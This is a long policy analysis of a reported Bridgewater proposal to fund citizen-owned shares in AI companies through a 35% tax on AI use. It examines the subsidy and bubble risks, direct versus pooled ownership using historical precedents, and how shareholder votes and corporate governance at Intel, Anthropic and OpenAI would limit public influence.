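The Bank of Japan made a large profit on paper but found it hard to sell its holdings. To avoid pushing prices down, it announced a plan in September 2025 to sell so slowly that it would need more than a century to finish. Under direct distribution, citizens, rather than the government, would decide when to sell. If most of them sold as soon as they received their shares, their sales would cancel most of the effect of the government's purchases. If they held their shares for years and then panicked and sold together, prices would fall much further than the government's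 buying had raised them in any one year.

### Would the plan prop up the industry?

The critics in HedgeCo.Net's report fear that the purchases would amount to public support for the industry. Whether they would depends largely on who sells the shares. Suppose an AI company has 100 shares worth $10 each. If the government buys ten of them from an early investor, the investor gets $100 and the company gets nothing. If the company creates ten new shares and sells them to the government, the company gets the $100 and can spend it on computing. Citizens then own 10 of 110 shares, or about 9%.

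Buying new shares would finance the AI industry with public money. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, which is about three-quarters of Bridgewater's $600 billion. The public would get shares in return, but that would hardly reassure critics who think AI companies are already building too fast.

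Buying existing shares helps a company less directly. If the purchases push up the share price, the company can get more money from each new share it issues later and hire staff with smaller grants of stock. There is some evidence of this from Japan. *Bank of Japan Equity Purchases* (2021), by Ben Charoenwong, Randall Morck and Yupana Wiwattanakantang, found that companies issued more shares when the Bank's purchases raised their price, but mostly kept the proceeds as cash and short-term investments. An AI developer short of computing power would be more likely to spend the money.

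However, the same companies would pay the tax. If Anthropic had faced a 35% tax in the third quarter and had kept its customers' total bills unchanged, about $4.4 billion of its $16.8 billion in revenue would have gone to the government. Its operating loss would have been nearly $5 billion instead of $567 million. If it had passed the tax on, customers would have paid more and presumably used less.

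Suppose a developer sells $100 of AI use a year at a cost of $60, and investors value it at 27 times its sales, or $2,700. If it adds the whole tax to its prices and loses a fifth of its business, its profit falls from $40 to $32. If investors still pay the same multiple of profit, its value falls by 20% to $2,160. The tax raises $28 a year, which buys about 1.3% of the company each year and about 5% over four years.

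If prices respond as they did in Japan, those purchases raise the share price by about 5%, and the developer is still worth about 16% less than it was before the tax. If each dollar of purchases instead adds $5 to market value, as Gabaix and Koijen estimate, the purchases raise the share price by about 26%, which roughly cancels the effect of the tax. That estimate is probably too high for individual companies, so the plan would be more likely to lower developers' share prices than to prop them up. A developer that had to absorb some of the tax itself would lose more.

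A tax on the use of models would not fall on most of the sales of a chip maker such as Nvidia. Nvidia would lose some business if customers used less AI, but it would also gain a large new buyer for its shares if it were on the government's list. The wider the definition of "leading AI companies", the more the plan would take from AI developers' customers and owners to buy out the shareholders of the developers' suppliers. The objection that the plan is a subsidy is probably strongest for these suppliers.

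### Buying into a bubble

Bridgewater has been warning its clients about an AI bubble for two years. In September 2024, Jensen believed the bubble was still to come, according to the summary on Bridgewater's website. In *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase*, from December 2025, he saw "a reasonable probability" that one would arrive soon. A year earlier, he had thought most AI-related companies were cheap relative to their likely future. Now their prices already reflected expectations of significant growth, and the companies needed huge sums from outside investors. Previously, the big technology firms had paid for most of the construction with their own cash.

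Early in 2026, in *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, Jensen expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $650 billion that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The $650 billion is more than Bridgewater's tax might raise by 2030. To pay for the investment, the four companies were buying back fewer of their own shares, which removed a source of support for their share prices. Jensen also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could not justify their valuations without a convincing path to "massive future profits", partly at other companies' expense. By July 2026 he was telling clients that the laboratories would face a shortage of capital.

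In December 2025 Jensen still saw a favourable outlook for much of the AI industry, and he described the ways the boom could fail as possibilities, not as what he expected. If a bubble lies ahead, share prices may also rise a good deal first. Ray Dalio, who no longer runs Bridgewater, is gloomier. He expects AI to be both a great gain for productivity and a bubble with "devastating effects on many people" (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*).

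One of the dangers Jensen listed in 2025 was a popular backlash that led to much more aggressive regulation. A 35% tax on AI use is a fair example of what an investor would have worried about. Just announcing the tax might lower share prices, which would hurt current shareholders but let the government buy shares for less.

If the shares are overpriced when the government buys them, much of the public's money goes to the sellers. Suppose the government pays $1,750 for a citizen's shares and they turn out to be worth half that. The citizen ends up with shares worth $875, and the sellers keep the other $875. The Nasdaq index, which is full of technology companies, fell even further, by 78%, between March 2000 and October 2002, and took until 2015 to regain its peak. A similar fall would leave the citizen with about $385.

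Spreading the purchases over several years would reduce the losses from a crash. Suppose AI shares cost $100 for two years, crash to $30 in the third and recover to $40 in the fourth. If the government had spent $600 billion at the start, its shares would be worth $240 billion at the end. If it had instead spent $150 billion each year, it would have bought many more shares after the crash, and its holding would be worth $470 billion.

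But a crash would probably also reduce spending on AI, and with it the revenue from the tax. If the tax brought in only $75 billion in each of the last two years, the government would have spent $450 billion on shares worth about $295 billion, a loss of roughly a third. Because revenue from a token tax rises and falls with AI spending, the government would have the least money to invest when AI shares are cheap, unlike Hong Kong, which could buy in a panic because it had reserves.

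The government could copy that by keeping part of the revenue in cash until prices fell. If the laboratories then ran short of capital, as Jensen expects, the government could buy new shares from them on good terms. That might be the public's best bargain under the plan, but it would also look much like a bailout. Officials would also have to decide when AI shares were cheap enough to buy, which would give them the kind of control over timing that Jensen wants to take away from politicians.

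## Would citizens hold the shares themselves or through a fund?

According to press reports, Bridgewater's plan would put the shares in citizens' own accounts. The main alternative is a pooled fund that gives each citizen an equal claim on its payouts. The two would differ greatly in what happens when a citizen dies, moves abroad or runs short of money.

### Running the two systems

Giving people shares directly would require an account for each of roughly 340 million people. The Treasury has already opened investment accounts for most children, but adults would need new ones. The Treasury could create these automatically from Social Security numbers and ask people to prove their identity before they sold anything. A pooled fund would need only a list of recipients and where to send their money, which the tax and Social Security agencies already have for most adults.

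Small accounts are expensive to run relative to what they hold. If record-keeping, tax forms and phone calls cost $10 a year per account, or about 0.6% of a $1,750 holding, direct distribution would cost $3.4 billion a year. A pooled fund that held $600 billion and spent 0.05% of it a year on management would cost $300 million, less than $1 a person, plus the cost of sending out dividends. Direct distribution would also involve many fractional shares. A citizen who received $440 in a year, split equally among five companies, would have $88 for each, less than the price of one Anthropic share in early December (about $120).

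A single trust could hold all the shares and record how much belonged to each person. That would make direct distribution cheaper while leaving people free to sell, so cost alone doesn't settle the choice. The rights people have over their stake matter more. The table shows the usual arrangement in each system, though Congress could change any of it.

| What happens | Direct distribution | Pooled fund |
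|---|---|---|
| A child is born | The child gets shares only if the government still has some to give | The child gets the same claim as everyone else |
| Someone dies | Heirs inherit the shares | The claim ends and the fund keeps the shares |
| Someone moves abroad | The owner keeps the shares | The law can stop payments, as Alaska does with its oil dividend |
| Someone needs money | The owner sells, unless the law forbids it | The person waits for the next dividend |

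Births would gradually undo an equal distribution even if nobody sold. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, so twenty years after a one-time distribution about 70 million people would have received nothing from the government, while some others would have inherited several holdings. Giving every newborn $1,750 would cost about $6.3 billion a year. The tax could cover that if it raises $150 billion a year, but it would have to stay in place for as long as the payments continued.

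Owning shares could also disqualify poor people from benefits. Supplemental Security Income, which supports disabled and older people with little money, has long excluded single people with more than $2,000 in savings and other countable assets. Someone with $300 in the bank and $1,750 in AI shares would be over the limit unless Congress exempted the shares. An unsellable claim on a pooled fund would be less likely to count as an asset, though the dividends might count as income.

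### Free shares in British Columbia

The Canadian province of British Columbia tried giving shares directly to residents in 1979. A previous government had bailed out pulp mills, sawmills and other resource businesses. Premier Bill Bennett wanted to privatise them, so his government moved them into a new company, the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation, and offered every resident five free shares worth C$6 each. People had until 15 June to apply and could also buy up to 5,000 shares each (North Shore News, 1979).

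According to BCBusiness' *1970s*, 87% of residents took the free shares, which implies about two million people. They bought another C$487 million worth, or about 81 million shares at C$6 each, compared with roughly 10 million free ones. People with savings to invest therefore owned most of the company from the start.

The price rose to C$9 in early 1980, which made five shares worth C$45. But the company had paid the province only about C$150 million for its assets, so most of what it owned was cash residents had just invested. It spent heavily on the coal producer Kaiser Resources during a boom in resource prices. The shares fell below C$4 by the autumn of 1982 and below C$3 in 1984, and a share consolidation in 1995 wiped them out. Residents who had bought the maximum and held on lost C$30,000, while those who had kept only their free shares lost a C$30 gift.

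### Vouchers in Czechoslovakia and Russia

Czechoslovakia distributed a much larger part of its economy. In 1992 any adult could buy a book of 1,000 investment points for about a week's average wage and bid the points for shares in nearly 1,500 state companies. About 8.5 million people took part. After the country split in 1993, about six million Czechs joined a second round.

Few people knew what a cement works or a brewery was worth, and hundreds of new investment funds offered to bid on their behalf. The most famous was Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised people ten times the price of their voucher book after a year and a day. Funds collected about 70% of the voucher points in the first round. By 1996 some 15 funds owned two-thirds of all shares on the Prague exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up*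 (1996).

Kočenda, in *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance*, found that ownership of individual Czech voucher-privatised firms was also highly concentrated among a few large owners in 1996, and became steadily more so up to 1999. Concentration alone did not explain changes in firms' performance. The danger for small holders was that controlling owners could strip a company, for example by selling its best factory cheaply to another firm they owned. Czechs called this "tunnelling". People who sold early often made several times what they had paid for the voucher book, while many who stayed in Kožený's funds lost most of their stake.

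From October 1992, Russia offered vouchers to almost everyone, including children, and about 144 million people collected one for a token fee. They could sell the vouchers at once, and many did, typically for the equivalent of $5 to $20. In most firms, managers and workers used a right to buy 51% of the shares cheaply before outsiders could bid. By 1994 these insiders owned around two-thirds of a typical privatised company, and managers went on to buy shares from their workers.

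In Russia, as in Czechoslovakia, funds sprang up to pool small holdings. *Investment Privatization* says they arose because millions of scattered owners could not supervise managers. Some 600 Russian funds gathered about a third of the vouchers, but many collapsed or disappeared, and their investors got little or nothing. Many of Russia's largest fortunes came from a 1995 scheme separate from the vouchers, in which banks lent the government money and ended up with large stakes in oil and metals companies.

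Much of this would be hard to repeat with shares in listed American companies. A Russian who sold a voucher outside a railway station had little idea what it could buy, whereas an American can sell a Microsoft share at the market price within seconds. American regulators and courts also make it much harder to loot a listed company than it was in the Czech Republic, which had no securities commission until 1998.

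If citizens held the shares themselves, ownership would probably become concentrated again, because people who urgently need money would still sell first and people who know little about investing would still hand their shares to whoever advertised best. The sellers would at least have received a fair price. British Columbia is the more worrying precedent for people who keep their shares, because shareholders there who did so lost nearly everything without anyone cheating them.

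### Trump Accounts

The United States already has a system for giving shares to children. Congress created Trump Accounts in 2025, and they opened on 4 July 2026. Each is a type of individual retirement account (IRA), a personal savings account with tax advantages, for a child under 18 with a Social Security number. The government adds $1,000 for children born from 2025 to 2028 if a parent asks for it. A child must be an American citizen to get the $1,000 but not to have an account, according to proposed rules from the Treasury and the IRS. Congress could make the same distinction for AI shares.

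Before 30 July, the Treasury had processed Trump Account applications for about 5.6 million of 73.4 million eligible children, and officials estimated that voluntary enrolment would have stalled near 50%, according to *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (Almazora, 2026). The Treasury therefore began opening the remaining accounts itself on 1 October. A single trust pools and invests the money in these automatic accounts and keeps a separate balance for each child.

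People do not always use accounts that are opened for them. FitzGerald (2026), in *Does Your Child Have A Share Of The $6 Billion Sitting Unclaimed*, reported that parents had claimed only about 164,000 of the 60 million automatic accounts after a week. Claims have sped up since, reaching nearly a million in the five days before 1 December. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), more than 27 million of the nearly 70 million accounts held a total of over $9 billion, or roughly $330 per funded account. Most accounts were therefore still empty. About 1.7 million children, a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000.

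The programme is young, and parents have no deadline for claiming an account. But Britain's older Child Trust Funds suggest that many people never find out what they own. FitzGerald notes that about 827,000 of the 3.8 million matured funds, more than a fifth, are still unclaimed. AI shares could also go unclaimed if they were given directly to citizens, and the people who overlooked them might well be those with the least experience of investing.

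The accounts would need changes to suit Bridgewater's plan. Money in them must go into low-fee funds that follow a broad index of mainly American companies, such as the S&P 500. Treasury and the IRS point out that the law excludes single-industry indexes, which rules out an AI fund. However, temporary rules from September let charities and governments give children shares in individual companies, as long as the shares are listed on an American exchange. A government that had bought Anthropic shares could apparently deposit them under these rules, but it could not deposit OpenAI shares because OpenAI is still private.

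Elon Musk will probably be the first to test the rules. In October he promised every child in America a share in SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI. By late November, the promise had changed to one share from SpaceX for every "active" Trump Account, with a matching share from Musk (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). At the mid-October price, the two shares were worth about $290.

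Families cannot refuse donated shares, and they generally cannot sell them for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. The Treasury reasons in the regulations that a holding period may make families "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation", which is close to Jensen's argument for shares. *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) quotes Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who objects that families can choose neither the company nor the timing. Jane Ditelberg, a tax specialist at Northern Trust, sees room for a legal challenge, because the law allows only index funds and a court might decide that forcing a child to hold one company's shares is an investment decision. Congress could remove that doubt by permitting AI shares in the same law that created the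 token tax.

### Selling now or holding for later

Children generally cannot take money out of a Trump Account before the year they turn 18. After that, withdrawals are subject to income tax and, before age 59½, usually a 10% penalty, according to Western CPE, a training company for accountants. Those rules may suit a newborn, but they would not suit the claims handler who lost her job to an AI model, because she would have to sell her $1,750 in shares and withdraw the money to put it toward her rent.

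If everyone can sell, the people with the least savings have the strongest reasons to do so. Someone who owes $1,750 on a credit card at 20% interest pays $350 a year in interest, while the same amount in shares that return 7% earns about $120. Selling the shares to clear the debt is sensible, but it leaves that person with no stake in AI. If the poorer half of the population did this, half of the $600 billion in shares would soon belong to people who already had money to invest.

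A lock would keep ownership broad by making indebted people hold an investment that returns less than their debt costs. Some would try to get around it by borrowing against the shares, probably at a high rate. American law discourages this with ordinary IRAs by treating any part the owner pledges to a lender as a withdrawal, and a lock on AI shares would need a similar rule.

Congress could instead bar people from selling their shares unless they lose their jobs. State unemployment offices already check who has been laid off, so the shares could be sold within weeks. The rule would miss many self-employed people, as well as graduates who never find a first job because AI does the work. Many people would also be selling during mass layoffs, and if share prices were low then, they would have to accept those prices.

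A pooled fund keeps ownership equal without restricting anyone's personal property, because nobody has shares of their own to sell. But its dividends would be far too small to replace the claims handler's wages. The fund could pay more to people who had lost their jobs and less to everyone else, but politicians or officials would then decide who got the benefits and when, which Jensen wants to avoid.

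### Chile's pension withdrawals

Chile's retirement accounts are a test of Jensen's belief that personal ownership limits politicians' power. Since 1981 employees have had to save 10% of their wages in personal accounts. Private companies manage the accounts, and people normally cannot withdraw the money until they retire. By early 2020 the accounts held over $200 billion, equal to more than 80% of the country's annual output.

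When the pandemic arrived, opposition lawmakers proposed letting people withdraw part of their savings. Only Chile's president can introduce ordinary pension bills, so the lawmakers used a constitutional amendment instead. President Sebastián Piñera opposed the idea but signed the amendment into law on 24 July 2020, according to Al Jazeera's *Chileans tapped into pensions to survive the pandemic*. Congress allowed a second withdrawal in December and a third in the spring of 2021.

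In each round of pandemic withdrawals, people in Chile could generally take out up to 10% of their pension savings without showing that they had lost income. Anyone with less than about $1,400 could take everything. According to CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, about 11 million people asked for money and received close to $50 billion. *Early Pension Withdrawals in Chile During the Pandemic*, by Fuentes, Mitchell and Villatoro, reports that the withdrawals left some 4.2 million people with no retirement savings.

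In *The Chilean pension withdrawals and the 2025 reform*, Inzunza and Madeira (2025) found that poorer households withdrew a larger percentage of their savings. In their simulations, the pensions workers had funded themselves fell by an average of 21%, but total retirement income fell by only 8% because the state would pay larger pensions to people with little of their own. Future taxpayers would therefore cover much of the loss.

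The withdrawals may still have been right for many families, since unemployment had risen sharply and some needed money for food decades before retirement. The withdrawals matter for Bridgewater's plan because politicians decided when people could use their own money. Allowing withdrawals was popular with voters, and ownership may have made it easier, because people could see a balance in their own name and ask why they couldn't have it. Political resistance eventually stopped the withdrawals when Congress rejected a fourth one in late 2021.

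Personal accounts do not always prevent confiscation either. In 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth nearly $30 billion and moved their owners into the state pension system. That would be much harder in the United States, where the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Congress could still tax the shares heavily, but Americans would probably be safer from confiscation if they owned AI shares outright than if they had a claim on a pooled fund. However, any ban on selling the shares would last only as long as Congress could resist voters who wanted to sell.

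## Who would control the votes?

Shareholders influence a company mainly by electing its directors, who hire the chief executive and oversee the business. They also vote on mergers and a few other matters. At the chip maker Intel's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders elected eleven directors, approved the auditor and two share plans for staff, cast an advisory vote on executives' pay and rejected three shareholder proposals, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the American securities regulator. They had no vote on which chips to make or what to charge. Shareholders in an AI company would normally have no vote on whether a new model was safe to release, so citizens who cared about that would need directors who shared their concern.

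### Five ways to cast the votes

Since Bridgewater reportedly wants citizens to own the shares directly, the simplest arrangement is for citizens to vote them. The main risk is that few would. In *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022), Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found that individual American investors vote only about a third of their shares, and that people with larger holdings are more likely to vote. At Intel's meeting, brokers held about 15% of all shares for customers who had sent no instructions, so those shares counted only in the vote on the auditor. Another 21% were not represented.

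If citizens own 10% of a company, vote a third of their shares and split 60 to 40, their votes give the side they prefer a net gain of less than 1% of the company's shares.

Voting would be easier if people could give standing instructions, choosing a general voting policy instead of studying every proposal. In February 2024 BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, began offering this choice to 3 million small investors in its biggest exchange-traded fund, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock opens its biggest ETF to proxy voting choice* (2024). But somebody still has to write the policies and decide what happens to the votes of people who never choose one.

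A public board could vote all the shares together, as the managers of Norway's oil fund do. That would give citizens much more weight, but officials might use the votes for political purposes, such as saving a data centre in an important senator's state.

A private manager would be further from politics, but this could give a firm nobody elected influence over AI. The firm might also hesitate to oppose a company's executives if it hoped to manage the company's staff pension plan.

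The manager could instead cast the public's votes in the same proportions as everyone else's, called mirror voting. This helps whoever already has the most votes. Suppose a founder has 46% of the votes, other investors have 44% and the public has 10%. The founder can lose if the public votes independently, but mirror voting gives the founder 46/90 of the public's votes, or about five percentage points, which brings the founder's total to 51%, enough to win every time.

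Non-voting shares would have the same effect, because the founder would then have 46 of the remaining 90 votes. They would also leave citizens with little protection, except the courts, against the kind of asset-stripping that followed Czech privatisation. Anthropic already has non-voting shares. Amazon and Google hold some, and the company has put others, worth about 5% of its equity, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

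### What 10% of a company could decide

A 10% stake would make the public one of the largest shareholders in almost any big company. At Intel, it would be about 502 million shares, each with one vote. The table shows what percentage of Intel's shares would have had to be voted the other way to reverse four of the shareholder vote results in May 2026, ignoring abstentions.

| Intel's vote on | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Shares that would have had to switch |
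|---|---|---|---|
| Main share plan for staff | 2,715 | 507 | 22% of the company |
| Executives' pay | 2,795 | 422 | 24% |
| Separating the jobs of chair and chief executive | 380 | 2,836 | 24% |
| The director with the fewest votes | 2,943 | 282 | 26% |

A 10% holder that switched sides would not have changed any result at that meeting. Its votes would matter more in a close contest, such as a disputed merger or an investor's campaign to replace directors.

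Public shareholders have much less power at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before its public share sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board through a single special share. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Holders of ordinary voting shares, called Class A, split the other 49.9%. Neither special share carries a claim on profits.

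If the public owned 10% of Anthropic in Class A shares, it would have about 5% of these general votes, or slightly more because some of the other shares carry no votes. As long as the founders agreed, the public could not change any result, even if every other Class A shareholder voted with it. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that they would generally be unable to affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

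If most of the founders cannot agree, however, their special share follows the split among Class A votes. A 10% holder could then decide the result if the other Class A shareholders were closely divided. The founders' share also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The trust's power has no end date, but Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust also does not set strategy or manage the business, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. A citizen who won over the trustees would therefore have no direct say in decisions about a model.

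The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the company after its reorganisation in October 2025, and Microsoft, employees and other investors owned the rest. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, says that shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and that investors other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in a year.

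A 10% public holding could not choose an OpenAI director, but it might help the Foundation block a director's removal. If the Foundation's shares count in a removal vote, its 26% is less than the third needed to block it, but adding the public's 10% would bring the total to 36%, which is enough. Later share sales may have reduced the Foundation's stake, and if it fell below about 23%, the two holdings together could not block a removal. The public's help might not matter much, because the Foundation could also appoint a like-minded replacement.

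The Foundation and the company are not very separate, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to critics in the *OpenAI Report Card*. The voting rules may change again if OpenAI sells shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork to do so in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

Founders often control technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg has shares with extra votes at Meta, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class have slightly trailed.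 Citizens might therefore earn good returns without any influence over the companies. But the comparison doesn't prove that founders' control helps, since the founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on it.

### How Washington has handled company stock

In August 2025 the American government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion that it was already due to pay the company under earlier programmes. It got no seat on the board, according to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025). The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, must vote for the board's candidates and follow the board's recommendations.

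Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out three exceptions. The department may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement, make it much harder for Intel to comply with it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. A determined administration could interpret the third exception very broadly. The department can also change the terms by itself to comply with new federal laws, so Congress could remove the limit on voting.

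The limit may well have held at the 2026 meeting, where the board won every vote, though the published totals don't show how the government voted. But the government can put pressure on Intel without voting. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept his job. The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. Because cheap new shares for the government would hurt existing shareholders, the warrants give Intel a financial reason not to sell that business.

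Congress set a stricter rule for the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement plan for federal employees and members of the armed forces. The plan holds more than $1 trillion, much of it in shares. Neither its board nor any other government agency may vote those shares. Private managers, now mainly BlackRock and State Street, vote them instead. In a 2017 audit, the Department of Labor set out to check that BlackRock's trust company was following its own voting guidelines rather than the government's.

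This has kept officials from casting the votes, but politicians still dispute how the votes are used. Senators Pat Toomey and Ron Johnson complained that the two managers were using federal employees' shares to promote their own environmental and social views, according to ASPPA, an association of pension professionals. In November 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring the managers from voting the shares, according to Ballotpedia's *Senator proposes limits on proxy voting in federal retirement plan* (2025). If nobody voted them, every other shareholder would gain influence, just as they would if the shares carried no vote.

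Politicians have also affected what the plan buys. In 2020 its board was about to move the international fund to an index that included Chinese companies. The Trump administration told it to stop, and the board postponed the change within days. The board later chose an index without Chinese companies. A fund for "leading AI companies" would give officials many more such decisions to influence, because somebody would have to keep deciding which companies belonged in it.

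The National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust relies on its trustees to limit politicians' influence. Congress created it in 2001 so that the railway workers' pension system, which had held government bonds, could also buy shares. Railway unions choose three of the seven trustees, railway companies choose three, and those six choose the seventh. The trust is not a federal agency, and its trustees must act solely in the interests of the pension system. The federal board that pays the pensions can sue if the trust breaks the law, but it does not pick the investments.

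There is no well-known case of politicians directing the trust's investments or votes. But it is a small test, because the trust manages only tens of billions of dollars, spread over many kinds of assets. The design would also be hard to copy for AI shares, because it depends on two organised groups with a direct interest in the pensions and good reasons to watch each other. The public has no equivalent of a railway union, and its usual representatives are the politicians such a trust is meant to keep out.

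### Regulating companies that citizens own

Jensen has warned that a few companies could control much of the world's computing capacity within a few years, according to Hedgeweek. Under Bridgewater's plan, citizens would probably own shares in the same companies the government was supposed to supervise most closely.

If citizens held $600 billion of AI shares, and share prices fell by 10% because a regulator delayed a dangerous model, citizens would lose $60 billion on paper, or about $175 each. They would see the loss in their accounts that evening, but not the accident that the delay may have prevented. Elected politicians would know this before they chose the regulator or decided its powers.

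Direct distribution would at least keep that loss out of the government's accounts. But the token tax would create a similar conflict whoever owned the shares. At a 35% rate, stopping a model with $10 billion in annual sales would cost the Treasury $3.5 billion a year if customers did not switch to another taxed model.

Some evidence suggests that governments are lenient with organisations they own. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones were more likely to break clean-air and drinking-water rules, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. But governments owned those facilities outright, so fines would have come out of public budgets. A 10% public stake in an AI company would give regulators a weaker reason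 for leniency. More than half of American households already own some shares, often in technology companies through retirement funds, and governments still regulate those companies.

Governments might also use regulation to protect the companies they had invested in. In its 2025 filing, Intel warned investors that the government's interests might differ from theirs, and that the government's stake and its power over laws affecting Intel could limit the company's future deals. A government that had put Anthropic and OpenAI shares in every voter's account might be slow to approve a cheaper rival whose success would make those shares less valuable. Buying shares in the whole market would reduce this problem, because many other companies in the portfolio would benefit from cheaper AI.

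### Owning all the rivals

Competition between AI developers can also hurt an investor who owns shares in several of them. Suppose Anthropic cuts its prices and wins customers from OpenAI, raising Anthropic's profit by $100 million and lowering OpenAI's by $150 million. Someone who owns shares only in Anthropic benefits. An investor with 10% of each company gains $10 million from Anthropic but loses $15 million from OpenAI, so they would have preferred no price cut.

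Economists use the term common ownership for cases where the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied its effect on American airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They estimated that it made fares 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Investors might have bought into airlines with profitable routes, so the economists also looked at what happened after BlackRock bought a rival fund manager in 2009. The merger increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, for reasons unrelated to fares. They again found an effect on prices.

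Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disagreed in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the link between common ownership and fares came from airlines' market shares, which the earlier measure of common ownership had combined with investors' stakes. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with each company maximising its own profit than with companies acting in the interests of their common owners.

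Critics also ask how an investor with a small stake in each company could soften competition. Miguel Antón and colleagues suggest that one way is through executives' pay. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), they found that managers' pay depended less on their own company's performance when the company shared more owners with its rivals. A manager who gains little from beating a rival has less reason to start a price war, even if no shareholder has asked for higher prices.

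The evidence is too divided to predict that a 10% public stake would make AI more expensive. The risk would be greater if one board or manager voted all the shares than if citizens voted their own, because citizens would be unlikely to coordinate. If prices did rise, the public would probably lose. A 5% increase on $430 billion of sales would cost customers about $21.5 billion a year if they bought as much as before, and the public would get back only about $2.2 billion of that through a 10% stake.

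On the other hand, weaker competition might make AI safer. A developer racing a competitor may release a model before testing is finished. Someone who owns both companies has much less to gain from one of them finishing first.

### Could public owners press for safety?

Citizens share the damage from an AI accident as well as the profits from AI, so they have a reason to accept lower profits for more safety. The legal scholar Madison Condon made a similar argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). An investor with shares across the whole economy may lose more from global warming than it gains from one oil company's emissions, so it could benefit from making that company pollute less. Similarly, a public shareholder might support directors who would delay a risky model.

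At a company like Intel, a public holder would need allies to win a vote. Holders of about 64% of Intel's shares voted for or against most proposals, so a majority was about 32% of all shares. A public holder with 10% would need about four in ten of the other votes. This is difficult but possible. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and wanted the oil company to prepare for a move away from fossil fuels. Three of its candidates won seats on the board because large fund managers supported them.

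At Anthropic, no number of Class A votes could override the founders while they agreed with each other, so public shareholders would have to persuade the founders or the trustees. Anthropic's directors must already balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but ordinary shareholders can't replace directors who get that balance wrong.

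OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop the release of a model. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advises the government, to that committee and to its board. A public shareholder with 10% of OpenAI's shares would have no formal role in choosing the committee's members or making its decisions.

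Congress could ask for more than ordinary votes if the government bought new shares directly from a company. It could demand regular safety information, or seats on the board, which Senator Sanders's bill would require. It could also demand a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over particular decisions. The government has had one in U.S. Steel since 2025, which gives it powers over matters such as plant closures but no claim on the company's profits. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto a model's release without the public owning 10% of the company. But a law that required safety tests before release would also cover developers that refused to sell the government any shares.

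## How does the plan compare with sovereign wealth funds?

Norway and Alaska have each spent decades investing oil money for their people through a sovereign wealth fund. Bridgewater's plan would also use money from one industry to buy shares. But it would buy shares in a much narrower range of companies and, according to press reports, give them directly to citizens.

| | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Alaska Permanent Fund | Bridgewater's plan, as reported |
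|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | All the state's oil and gas revenue | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | A 35% tax on AI use |
| What it buys | Foreign shares, bonds, property and renewable energy | Shares, bonds, property and private investments, mostly outside Alaska | Shares in leading AI companies |
| Spread of risk | Thousands of companies in about 70 countries | Many kinds of assets around the world | One industry |
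| Withdrawals | About 3% of the fund a year | 5% of the fund's average value a year | No rule reported |
| Who benefits | Residents, through the government's budget | Residents, through a yearly dividend and the state budget | Citizens, through shares of their own |
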